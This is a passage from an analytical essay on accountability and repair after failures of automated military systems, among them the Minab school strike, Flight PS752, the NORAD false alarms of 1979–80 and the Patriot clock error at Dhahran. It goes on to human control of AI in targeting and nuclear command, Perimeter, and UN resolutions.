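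Suppliers have the most protection. Crootof writes that the government shields military contractors from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the cost of defects. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the American government and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat. There is a case for this rule, since courts are badly placed to judge decisions made in battle and suppliers might otherwise refuse to sell to the military. But under this rule, contracts have to hold suppliers responsible, as lawsuits do elsewhere. A contract for targeting software should at least specify who checks the age of the data, and the supplier should make sure that users know who that is.

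The new function in Maven would probably not help a plaintiff much. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier fault, because doing so would give companies a reason not to fix dangerous products.

Governments can compensate victims before these questions are resolved. The United States paid the families of Flight 655's victims without accepting liability, and it also made payments after Kunduz. Crootof wants permanent mechanisms for compensating civilians, partly because the cost would give the military a reason to avoid future mistakes. Paying the families in Minab would be harder while the government won't say that its missiles hit the school.

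The Pentagon disciplined 16 people after Kunduz but nobody after the 2021 strike in Kabul. For Minab, the most visible attempt so far to hold someone responsible has been political. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, one of which linked the cuts in civilian protection to the school. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles to a committee, which in practice stopped them for the rest of this Congress, as Tiền Phong's *Nỗ lực luận tội đi vào ngõ cụt* reports. Impeachment can address who made the cuts, but it is a poor way to find out why nobody corrected a database.

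### Flight PS752

Six years before Minab, Iran itself had to explain why its forces had shot down an airliner. In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and put its air defences on alert for a counterattack, but did not close its airspace. A few hours later, an IRGC unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which had just taken off for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. The unit was using a Russian-made Tor-M1, an automated system without AI in the current sense. Its radar detects and tracks aircraft, and an operator decides whether to fire.

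Iranian officials insisted for three days that a technical fault had caused the crash. By then, Western governments had said that their intelligence pointed to a missile, and videos of the impact were circulating. On 11 January Iran admitted that its forces had shot down the aircraft by mistake. The delay destroyed much of the trust that an admission might have earned. Iran also cleared the crash site quickly and kept the flight recorders until July, when experts read them in Paris.

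Iran's civil aviation authority published its final report in March 2021. The missile unit had moved and its crew had not properly realigned the system with north, so the directions it showed were off by more than 100 degrees. This made an airliner climbing away from the airport appear to be approaching from elsewhere. The operator could not reach the coordination centre and fired without permission. The case is technically similar to the loss of the Tornado in 2003, when the Patriot crew also had poor communications.

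A misaligned launcher plausibly explains why the operator saw a threat, but Iran's investigators were examining their own state's forces and gave outsiders little evidence to check this explanation. A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It still held senior Iranian officials responsible, because they had left the airspace open to airliners and failed to manage the risks of their own air defences.

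A month earlier, however, an Ontario court had held, on the balance of probabilities, that the shootdown was an intentional act of terrorism. It later awarded relatives of six victims 107 million Canadian dollars, plus interest. Iran did not defend the case, so no defence lawyers challenged the relatives' evidence. The forensic team's finding is a better guide to the operator's intentions, but it rests on a lack of evidence, and Iran controlled most of the evidence, so it doesn't prove much either. Ontario courts later held the airline liable too, because it had not shown that it properly assessed the risk of taking off.

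An Iranian military court convicted ten people in 2023. The commander of the missile unit received the longest sentence, reportedly ten years, and the others received one to three years. Many relatives rejected the trial because it did not include the senior officials who had kept the airspace open. Iran had also offered $150,000 for each victim, but many families refused the money because they wanted a full account first.

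Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice in July 2023, arguing that Iran had failed to prevent the shootdown and had not properly investigated or prosecuted it. They also opened a case at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) over the use of weapons against a civil aircraft. In March 2025, more than five years after the crash, ICAO's council decided that it could hear the case, and Iran appealed that decision to the International Court of Justice the following month.

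## Choosing between technical repair and procedural change

Once investigators know roughly what went wrong, officials must decide whether to change the system, the rules for using it, or both. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 allow a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches, because the Air Force tried both and government auditors later checked the results.

### The repairs of 1980

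In June 1980 a faulty chip put random 2s into messages that should have contained zeros, and no software compared the outgoing messages with the ones NORAD's computers had prepared. NORAD responded by adding a cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer calculates a short number from the contents of a message and attaches it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. A crude version would add up the digits, so a message sent as 000 with the sum 0 would be rejected if it arrived as 020. A real cyclic redundancy check uses a form of division, which catches many errors that would leave the sum unchanged.

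An error-detecting code can show that a message hasn't changed in transit, but not that it was true when it was sent. The simulated attack of November 1979 entered the system before the outgoing messages were written, so the messages reporting it would have carried valid codes.

The other main changes, which Hart and Goldwater and GAO describe, have gaps of their own:

| Change | Kind | What it prevents | What it leaves untouched |
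|---|---|---|---|
| Error-checking codes | Technical | Equipment garbling a message after the computer has prepared it | False data that enters earlier |
| A display at NORAD of outgoing messages, with an alarm when one reports missiles | Technical | NORAD sending false warnings without knowing it | The false warning itself, which somebody still has to notice and retract |
| A new format for line-test messages, with no field for missiles | Technical | A fault turning a routine test into an attack report | Errors in real warning messages |
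| A separate test facility | Technical | Test data reaching the live system | Broken components and misread sensor signals |
| Release of all warning messages by NORAD's commander | Procedural | Equipment sending a warning that nobody at NORAD has approved | A false attack that also appears on NORAD's own screens |
| Comparison of direct and processed data before SAC alerts its bomber crews | Procedural | An alert based only on NORAD's output | Faulty sensors, and radar data that SAC receives only through NORAD |

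Each technical fix deals with one known kind of fault. SAC's new rule covers any fault between the sensors and the screen, known or unknown, and SAC could adopt it without buying anything. But the rule works only because engineers had already built separate lines from some of the sensors, and it depends on an officer remembering to make the comparison at a frightening moment. The new message format is probably the best of the six changes, because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory and it removes the hazard instead of trying to detect it.

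The test facility shows how slow and narrow a technical repair can be. It began operating on 29 September 1980, more than ten months after the November 1979 alarm that prompted it, and it would not have prevented the alarm that a faulty chip caused in June 1980. According to a declassified memo from that month, the new alarm might look like the November one but had a different cause. The facility also gave engineers somewhere to reproduce faults. They had no such place in June, when NORAD left the live system unchanged in the hope that the error would recur (Borning 1987).

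### What the auditors found

In 1981 GAO blamed the false alarms on procedural errors and weak software checks on outgoing messages, a broader diagnosis than a faulty chip. It thought both kinds of failure could have been prevented and that the repairs should stop them from recurring.

Four years later, the head of GAO gave Congress a less reassuring account. Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, said that NORAD had dealt with the deficiencies behind the earlier alarms but that "false events have not stopped". He contrasted the cost of the repairs, over $16 million, with the 46-cent chip. The contrast is a little misleading because GAO had earlier priced the test facility alone at $16 million, so most of the money went on the November fault and hardly any on the chip.

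Bowsher did not say in his public testimony how many false events there had been or what caused them, so the testimony doesn't show that the repairs failed. The repairs may well have fixed the faults they were designed for while other faults kept appearing. Hart and Goldwater wrote in 1980 that false alerts would happen again and that the country would have to rely on people to recognise them.

Some of the other repairs had clearly helped. NORAD had built a bypass so that losing its communications computers would no longer bring down the whole system. It was also about to install an uninterruptible power supply. Without one, a commercial power failure could leave the computers without power for five or six minutes, a large part of a missile's flight time.

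Bowsher also found that NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts still processed data differently, so they could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known about this since 1980 and had resolved about half the differences. This complicates SAC's new rule, because an officer comparing two displays may find that they disagree when nothing is broken. Making the software identical would solve that problem but create a worse one, since the same programming mistakes would affect both displays. Agreeing on common definitions while keeping separately written programs would be safer.

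### The management behind the machines

Hart and Goldwater found that three Air Force commands shared the management of the warning system and a fourth developed its new equipment. They had no evidence that this arrangement caused the June alarms, but they doubted that anyone was treating the system as a whole. They wanted one commander to control the system's funding and maintenance. They also wanted to keep the job of judging whether an attack was under way separate from the job of responding to it.

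GAO found the same fragmentation in the project to modernise NORAD's computers, which involved eight contractors and four contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had told NORAD to use standard military computers that were too small for its work and not designed to process data in real time. NORAD postponed 49 warning requirements because it lacked computing capacity, and it spent nearly a quarter of its software resources on making the standard programs work. The National Security Archive attributes the November alarm to routine testing of an overloaded computer system. The shortage of capacity could help explain why anyone was testing on a live system, although GAO did not draw that connection.

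The senators and GAO disagreed about whether procurement law was delaying NORAD's computer upgrades. The senators wanted an exemption, complaining that NORAD had to buy warning computers through the same procedures as payroll computers, that an upgrade took five to seven years, and that the equipment was usually obsolete before anyone used it. GAO replied that NORAD had awarded its contracts in 34 months, which was normal, and that the delay came afterwards. Installation and testing were on course to take 121 months instead of the usual 30.

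GAO wrote its report for Representative Jack Brooks, whose name the procurement law carries, so its reasoning is worth checking. The dates show that most of the delay had other causes, and GAO was right that an exemption would not have rescued this project. But the "normal" 34 months was how long purchases took under the existing rules, and the senators were arguing that this was too long. They were right that the rules were slow. When officials treated the test facility as urgent, they got approvals in under two months that would ordinarily have taken 12 to 18.

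### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

The Patriot failed to intercept a Scud missile at Dhahran because of an error that a procedure could have limited until a technical fix arrived. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how the error grew. When a Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile should appear next and ignores everything outside that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time.

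The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on, then converted the count into seconds. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals. The computer had only 24 bits for the number, which made each tenth too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours it had counted 3,600,000 tenths, so the total error was:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

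A Scud travels a long way in that time.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system lost its target once the range gate had shifted by 50 per cent, after about 20 hours. GAO's distances imply that the Scud travelled at about 2,000 metres per second, but GAO elsewhere gives its speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or roughly 1,700 metres per second. At the lower speed, the final shift would be about 575 metres. At either speed, the final shift was five times what the system could tolerate.

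A steady clock error should mostly cancel out when a computer compares two readings taken moments apart. The mathematician Robert Skeel wrote in SIAM News in 1992 that it didn't cancel because programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the program but missed one, so the computer subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one. If Skeel is right, an incomplete repair helped cause the failure.

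On 11 February, two weeks before the failure, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, but officials didn't calculate this. They assumed that crews never ran the Patriot for that long, because the Army had designed it to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

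The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived on 25 February. The battery didn't fire, and 28 soldiers died. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Army officials told GAO that arranging wartime transport had caused the delay, whereas Ding emphasises that officials gave the fix a low priority. These explanations could both be true, because officials who thought the fault was harmless would have had little reason to look for faster transport.

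Restarting the computer reset its clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. A restart every eight hours would have taken a battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes a day, or 0.3 per cent of the time, and the six batteries at Dhahran could have taken turns. Adding "restart every eight hours" to the message of 21 February would probably have let the battery track the Scud. Whether it would have hit the Scud is less certain, since analysts later disputed how many Scuds the Patriots had destroyed. Corrected software was still the better permanent remedy, because it didn't rely on tired crews remembering to restart. But a new version took days to deliver and one to two hours to install, and crews needed a procedure to follow in the meantime.

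### Faults that begin in development

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* traces accidents like this one to the way armed forces buy software. The Pentagon has traditionally used a "waterfall" process, in which officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and operators test it near the end. By then it is usually too late and too expensive to change the basic design. Ding argues that this process produces confusing displays, hides problems that operators would have spotted, and leaves known problems unfixed. An engineer who worked on Aegis recalled that his team sent its software requirements to the Navy for review, then got one meeting of a few hours.

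Ding's clearest example is the August 2017 collision of the destroyer John S. McCain with an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's new steering system used touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and in backup mode several stations could take control of the steering. The crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The designers had not consulted the Navy's specialists in how people use equipment. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

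For contrast, Ding describes the software that scheduled flights for the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. An Air Force unit called Kessel Run had developed it in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the unit made several fixes within 12 hours.

This is good evidence for involving operators early, but it doesn't show how many accidents that would prevent. All four of Ding's cases are American and three are accidents, so there is no count of systems developed the same way that worked safely. Kessel Run's success was in a single operation, where a failure might have stranded an aircraft but would not have started a war. Ding accepts that continuous updating may not suit nuclear command and control, where every update could introduce a fault.

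Dhahran also fits the argument less well than Ding suggests. Operators consulted in the 1970s would probably have described a war in Europe too, so they might not have predicted a battery that stayed in one place for days. Feedback from the field was more important. American commanders had portable data recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Army learned about the shift because the Israelis used their recorders.

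### Do organisations learn the right lesson?

Scott Sagan is more pessimistic about repairs of any kind. He argues that military organisations learn badly from near-accidents because the causes are ambiguous, people protect their reputations, reports leave things out, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking. It is convenient to blame a broken chip or a careless operator, since nobody senior then has to answer for the failure.

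The record gives some support to Sagan's theory. After the June 1980 fault at NORAD, four separate teams studied whether tarnish on a chip's pins had caused it, and all four concluded that it had not. The more serious weakness was the design of a routine test message, which one wrong digit could turn into an attack report. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes and none to RCA, which developed Aegis. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but held nobody responsible for the software. Still, NORAD redesigned its test message and checked more than 3,000 wires, so it learned more from the fault than one would expect from Sagan's theory.

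Sagan also argues that an added safeguard can cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if headquarters lost contact with the base, the crew could report whether it was still there. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. There was no nuclear explosion, but one could have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it, which would have looked very much like the start of a Soviet attack.

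Researchers in the high-reliability tradition reply that they never promised perfect organisations, only described how some organisations catch most of their errors. The events of 1980 can serve as an example, since independent data exposed the false alarm and officers handled the second one much faster than the first. Sagan attributes the outcomes of his nuclear cases to luck, but the safeguards held in the end in all of them, which his critics can take as evidence of skill.

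This disagreement is hard to settle by adding more cases. High-reliability researchers admire the practice of letting experienced operators bypass procedures. The McCain's commander did something like that when he got used to steering in backup mode, which removed some built-in protections. A defender of high-reliability theory could answer that the crew was tired and poorly trained, so the ship wasn't a high-reliability organisation. But if every accident shows that the organisation wasn't reliable, no accident can count against the theory. Sagan's view has a similar weakness, because its defenders can always attribute a long period without accidents to luck.

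The disagreement matters less when someone is deciding whether to install a particular safeguard. Both sides would want to know whether the safeguard shares parts or data with the system it checks, and what happens when the safeguard fails.

### Adding AI checks to target data

The strike on the school in Minab, which followed from an outdated target record, has led to several proposals for technical repairs. One is to link MIDB, the official targeting database, to the systems in which analysts write remarks about imagery. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two of those systems have no link to it. A link could have shown the 2019 remarks about the Minab site to the people maintaining its record, although somebody would still have had to decide whether to change the record.

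Connecting databases also spreads mistakes. NORAD's simulated attack appeared at several command posts because they all drew on the same computer, and a wrong or tampered entry could spread through linked target databases in the same way. MIDB already holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists. An entry that describes a school as a naval base can therefore make the school a target and keep it off the no-strike list, so checking one list against the other gives little protection.

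Another proposal is to compare each target with public maps and have a person review any mismatch. In June the Pentagon introduced a similar project using agentic AI (software that carries out a series of steps by itself). Public maps are useful because their errors are largely independent of MIDB's. But a missing label does not show that a building is military, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. Looking up a thousand sites just before an attack might also reveal the target list. The military could avoid this by using its own stored copy of the map, but that copy would also go out of date.

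The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now look for errors in target intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. A person who spoke to Bloomberg said the error check had caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many errors it misses or how often it raises a false alarm. It can't correct the official databases by itself, so an error it catches may return in the next plan unless somebody fixes the record.

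Suppose, as an illustration, that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong and human reviewers miss half of those errors. Without an AI check, the result is 5 mistaken strikes. Now add a check that catches 8 of the 10 errors but also flags a tenth of the correct entries. It raises 107 flags, and staff resolve them all correctly. What happens next depends on how they treat the other 893 targets:

| | Staff still review unflagged targets | Staff stop reviewing them |
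|---|---|---|
| The check catches 8 errors in 10 | 1 mistaken strike | 2 |
| The check catches 3 errors in 10 | 3.5 | 7 |

A check that relies on the same old records and images as the target list might perform like the one in the bottom row. If staff treat the lack of a warning as approval, they will make more mistakes than they did without the check. This is a real possibility at Centcom, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them about stale data before it had that function.

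There is little public evidence on how good these checks are likely to be. Livingstone reported that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, but recognising a vehicle in a picture is a different task from noticing that a record is old. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the effect of the software is hard to separate from that of the policy.

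Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI may produce targets faster than people can authenticate them. Former officials made a similar point to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, saying that the systems had mostly done what their programmers intended and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. But the flags need not overwhelm reviewers. American and Israeli forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first month of the war. At the invented rates above, that would mean about 1,400 flags. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 230 hours, which is less than two people's full-time work for a month. Reviewing the unflagged targets as well would take roughly another 1,900 hours, or about a dozen more people, which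 a command able to launch 13,000 strikes in a month can provide.

Centcom has also reportedly strengthened its procedures for updating information on planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. This change addresses the Minab error most directly, because a recent picture of the site showed people outside a walled-off school. Like SAC's comparison of two displays, this check would catch a wrong entry regardless of its cause, provided someone has time to look.

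## Setting limits on what may be automated

Besides repairing an automated system to make it less likely to fail, states and militaries can bar it from some jobs altogether, however well it works. Armed forces have long set such limits for themselves by dividing authority and reviewing weapons before using them. Governments have had much less success agreeing on limits with one another.

### Who judges, who responds and who decides

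In 1980 NORAD judged whether an attack was under way, SAC readied the bombers, and the president would have decided whether to launch missiles. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the first two jobs separate. This makes sense because SAC would lose any bombers still on the ground if it dismissed a real warning, so it had an incentive to believe every warning. NORAD had no bombers and therefore lacked that incentive.

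This division helps only if the two organisations also have different data, as some command posts did in November 1979. AI could weaken the division without anyone deciding to. If one model summarises the warning data and then drafts the response options, a mistake in the summary will carry over into the options.

Separating judgement from response causes delay. In 2003 the US Air Force separated them by requiring its own controllers to approve each Patriot shot, and the delay made the Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles. Separation therefore suits decisions that take minutes or longer.

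States also reserve some decisions for named people, such as the American president for nuclear launches. This stops a machine or a junior officer from starting a war and makes clear who is accountable for the decision. But an enemy can kill the named person or cut off their communications, and fear of this is the main reason anyone has considered automating nuclear retaliation.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

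The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last rewritten in 2023. Before deployment, reviewers check that a weapon lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* explains. The directive doesn't specify that level or require a person to approve each target. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) overstate the requirement when they write that the directive mandates human involvement in every engagement.

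U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before deployment. But it exempts supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption seems to cover the Patriot's automatic mode, so a system like the one that shot down an F/A-18 in 2003 would probably not need this approval.

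Several changes in 2026 pointed towards more automation. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. A new chapter, quoted in a Bloomberg story that NDTV republished, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that future wars may require completely autonomous ones. The doctrine also cautions against relying too much on AI and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the present, so the response is compatible with the chapter, which is about the future.

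On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Yearly reviews would let officials tighten the rules after an accident, but also loosen them whenever a rival seemed to be getting ahead.

The memorandum also weakens a limit that suppliers had tried to set. The AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, agencies must now end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's policy, and must make sure that no company can disable or alter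 a system the military relies on. The first requirement gives suppliers a strong reason to keep quiet about doubts over reliability. The second is reasonable, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon during a battle.

Reviews are also getting faster. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones, and in November he issued what Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes as a corrected version. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the main changes in the September memo:

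- Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- A service may not repeat another service's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials should grant temporary approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.
- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

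The last point is sound, because troops can die when a defence arrives late. Sharing reviews is riskier, because a mistake in one review passes to every service that relies on it. The risk depends largely on how strictly officials interpret "the same use". The Patriots of 2003 had the same equipment they were built with, but many more friendly aircraft overhead. The Pentagon plans to set up a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, so reviewers will probably have many more systems to examine.

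### Promises about nuclear weapons

American policy on nuclear weapons has been stricter. In 2022 the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Guidance issued with President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum then banned AI that would remove the human. NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced the memorandum and its associated guidance, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. This may have ended the written ban, though not necessarily the practice. Congress also declared, in the defence act for 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. That declaration deals less with the information on which the president decides.

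Other nuclear powers have made promises of differing scope. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes two of them:

| Who | Commitment | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| China and the United States, 16 November 2024 | To "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not explicitly |
| Britain and France | To keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, where they are critical |
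| Russia | No comparable public pledge | – |

The Chinese-American statement was the first of its kind between those two governments, and Biden and President Xi Jinping could agree on it partly because it required little of them. Neither government had announced a plan to let a computer launch missiles. The statement leaves both free to use AI to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a reply. The British and French wording requires people to stay involved in those steps too, although their involvement could be as slight as reading a summary.

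Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Delegating Destruction* that Russia has made no such pledge. This doesn't show that Moscow plans to automate a launch, but Russia did inherit the best-known attempt to automate part of one.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, in case a first strike killed everyone who could order retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the steps:

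1. Once somebody had activated the system, it monitored sensors for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If it detected an explosion, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked.
3. If the link was dead, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

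Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the last decision to a person. It used fixed rules, not AI, and it may still be active in some form.

Perimeter's defenders can argue that it made a hasty launch less likely. Guaranteed retaliation reduces M, the loss from waiting in the earlier decision rule, so a leader can wait for stronger evidence of an attack. Perimeter itself waited for nuclear explosions instead of acting on a warning.

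Some American writers have proposed a Dead Hand for the United States, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond. Supporters of more automation also argue that AI could make early warning more accurate by processing data faster. Schwartz and Horowitz think this would help less against a country with a small arsenal, because there would be less data to process.

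There are serious objections to using AI in nuclear decisions. Designers have no real data on nuclear war with which to train or test a system, and a trained model's reasoning is harder to inspect than fixed rules. An intruder might also tamper with the model. An automated system can act before anyone notices a mistake, and a bombed city would not recover. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though the market recovered.

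A rough calculation shows how reliable such a system would have to be. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that an automated reply halves this to 1 in 2,000 by deterring attackers. If a war started by mistake is as bad as one started on purpose, the system reduces the total risk only if it launches by mistake less than once in 2,000 years. In the seven months from November 1979, American computers falsely reported attacks on four days. A system that fired on those reports alone would have exceeded that limit within a year. Perimeter would not have fired on any of them because nothing had exploded. The choice of trigger therefore matters far more than whether the system uses AI.

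A state can also guarantee a nuclear response without automating anything. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if the government is destroyed. This solves the same problem as Perimeter, but only for a country whose submarines are hard to find.

### Would an automated threat be more credible?

Automation could also help an aggressor. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. Strategists compare such a crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A country that visibly handed its launch decision to a computer might force its opponent to back down in the same way.

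Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in Britain with two samples of the public and one of members of parliament (MPs). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions said British and American intelligence had confirmed that the threat was in place.

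The table shows how the automated threat changed the answers:

| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO attacked | 12 points higher | Higher | No real difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
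| Expected chance of a launch by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent for the ordinary one. But 42 to 47 per cent supported defying Putin under either threat.

The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. The automated threat made them less willing to attack, although they didn't think it more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or that they thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are possible, but they differ from the steering-wheel theory, in which automation deters by making the threat more believable. The sample was small, and each MP judged both versions, so some may have noticed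 what the researchers were comparing.

A threat works by making defiance more dangerous than compliance. In the first study, automation raised the danger the public expected from defiance by 12 points, but it also raised the danger they expected of a mistaken launch, even if NATO complied, by 13. On average, automation did not make backing down any safer relative to defiance. People may have assumed that backing down would end the crisis and get the system switched off. If they expected it to stay on, they would have had little reason to give in.

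Schwartz and Horowitz call systems that automate threats extremely dangerous and say that nothing in the results suggests states should adopt them. They warn that a government bent on coercion might be tempted to do so, and that other states should prepare for this. The experiment clearly confirmed that the machine was on, but a real target would lack that confirmation and might suspect a bluff and attack. If the machine was on, nobody would be there to reconsider carrying out the threat.

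### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly:

- demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI
- urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming this and stating that such systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use
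- asks those states to inform relevant forums voluntarily about how they are putting the policies into practice
- calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures
- puts the subject on the agenda for its next annual session.

The General Assembly resolution is not binding. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

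A commentary from RSIS sets out their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. Britain, France and the United States objected that the resolution ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command and control, and China reasoned similarly. Pakistan argued that the resolution left out other risks that AI poses for nuclear weapons and overlooked differences in how states manage their forces.

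The Western objection is accurate, since the preamble mentions benefits only for verifying disarmament, but it is weak. Britain and France had already promised much of what the resolution calls for, so they could have voted for it and explained their reservation. They probably withheld support because they don't want states without nuclear weapons to set the standard, or to ask them each year how well they are meeting it. Their vote is not evidence that they want machines to launch missiles.

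States without nuclear weapons have continued to call for full human control over these weapons. On 5 December 2026, ETV Bharat reported that 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons had done so at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted.

### Talks on military AI and autonomous weapons

On the same day as resolution 80/23, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The Netherlands and South Korea, which also started a series of summits on responsible military AI, sponsored it. Its main practical result was three days of informal talks. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 but now voted against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American explanation that the resolution might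 lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

UN members met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI, but the United States stayed away. Delegates considered a binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), they reached no consensus and Russia firmly opposed anything binding, though most agreed that talks should continue.

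States have held talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The talks cover weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, whether or not they use AI. Many states favour a two-tier approach that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest.

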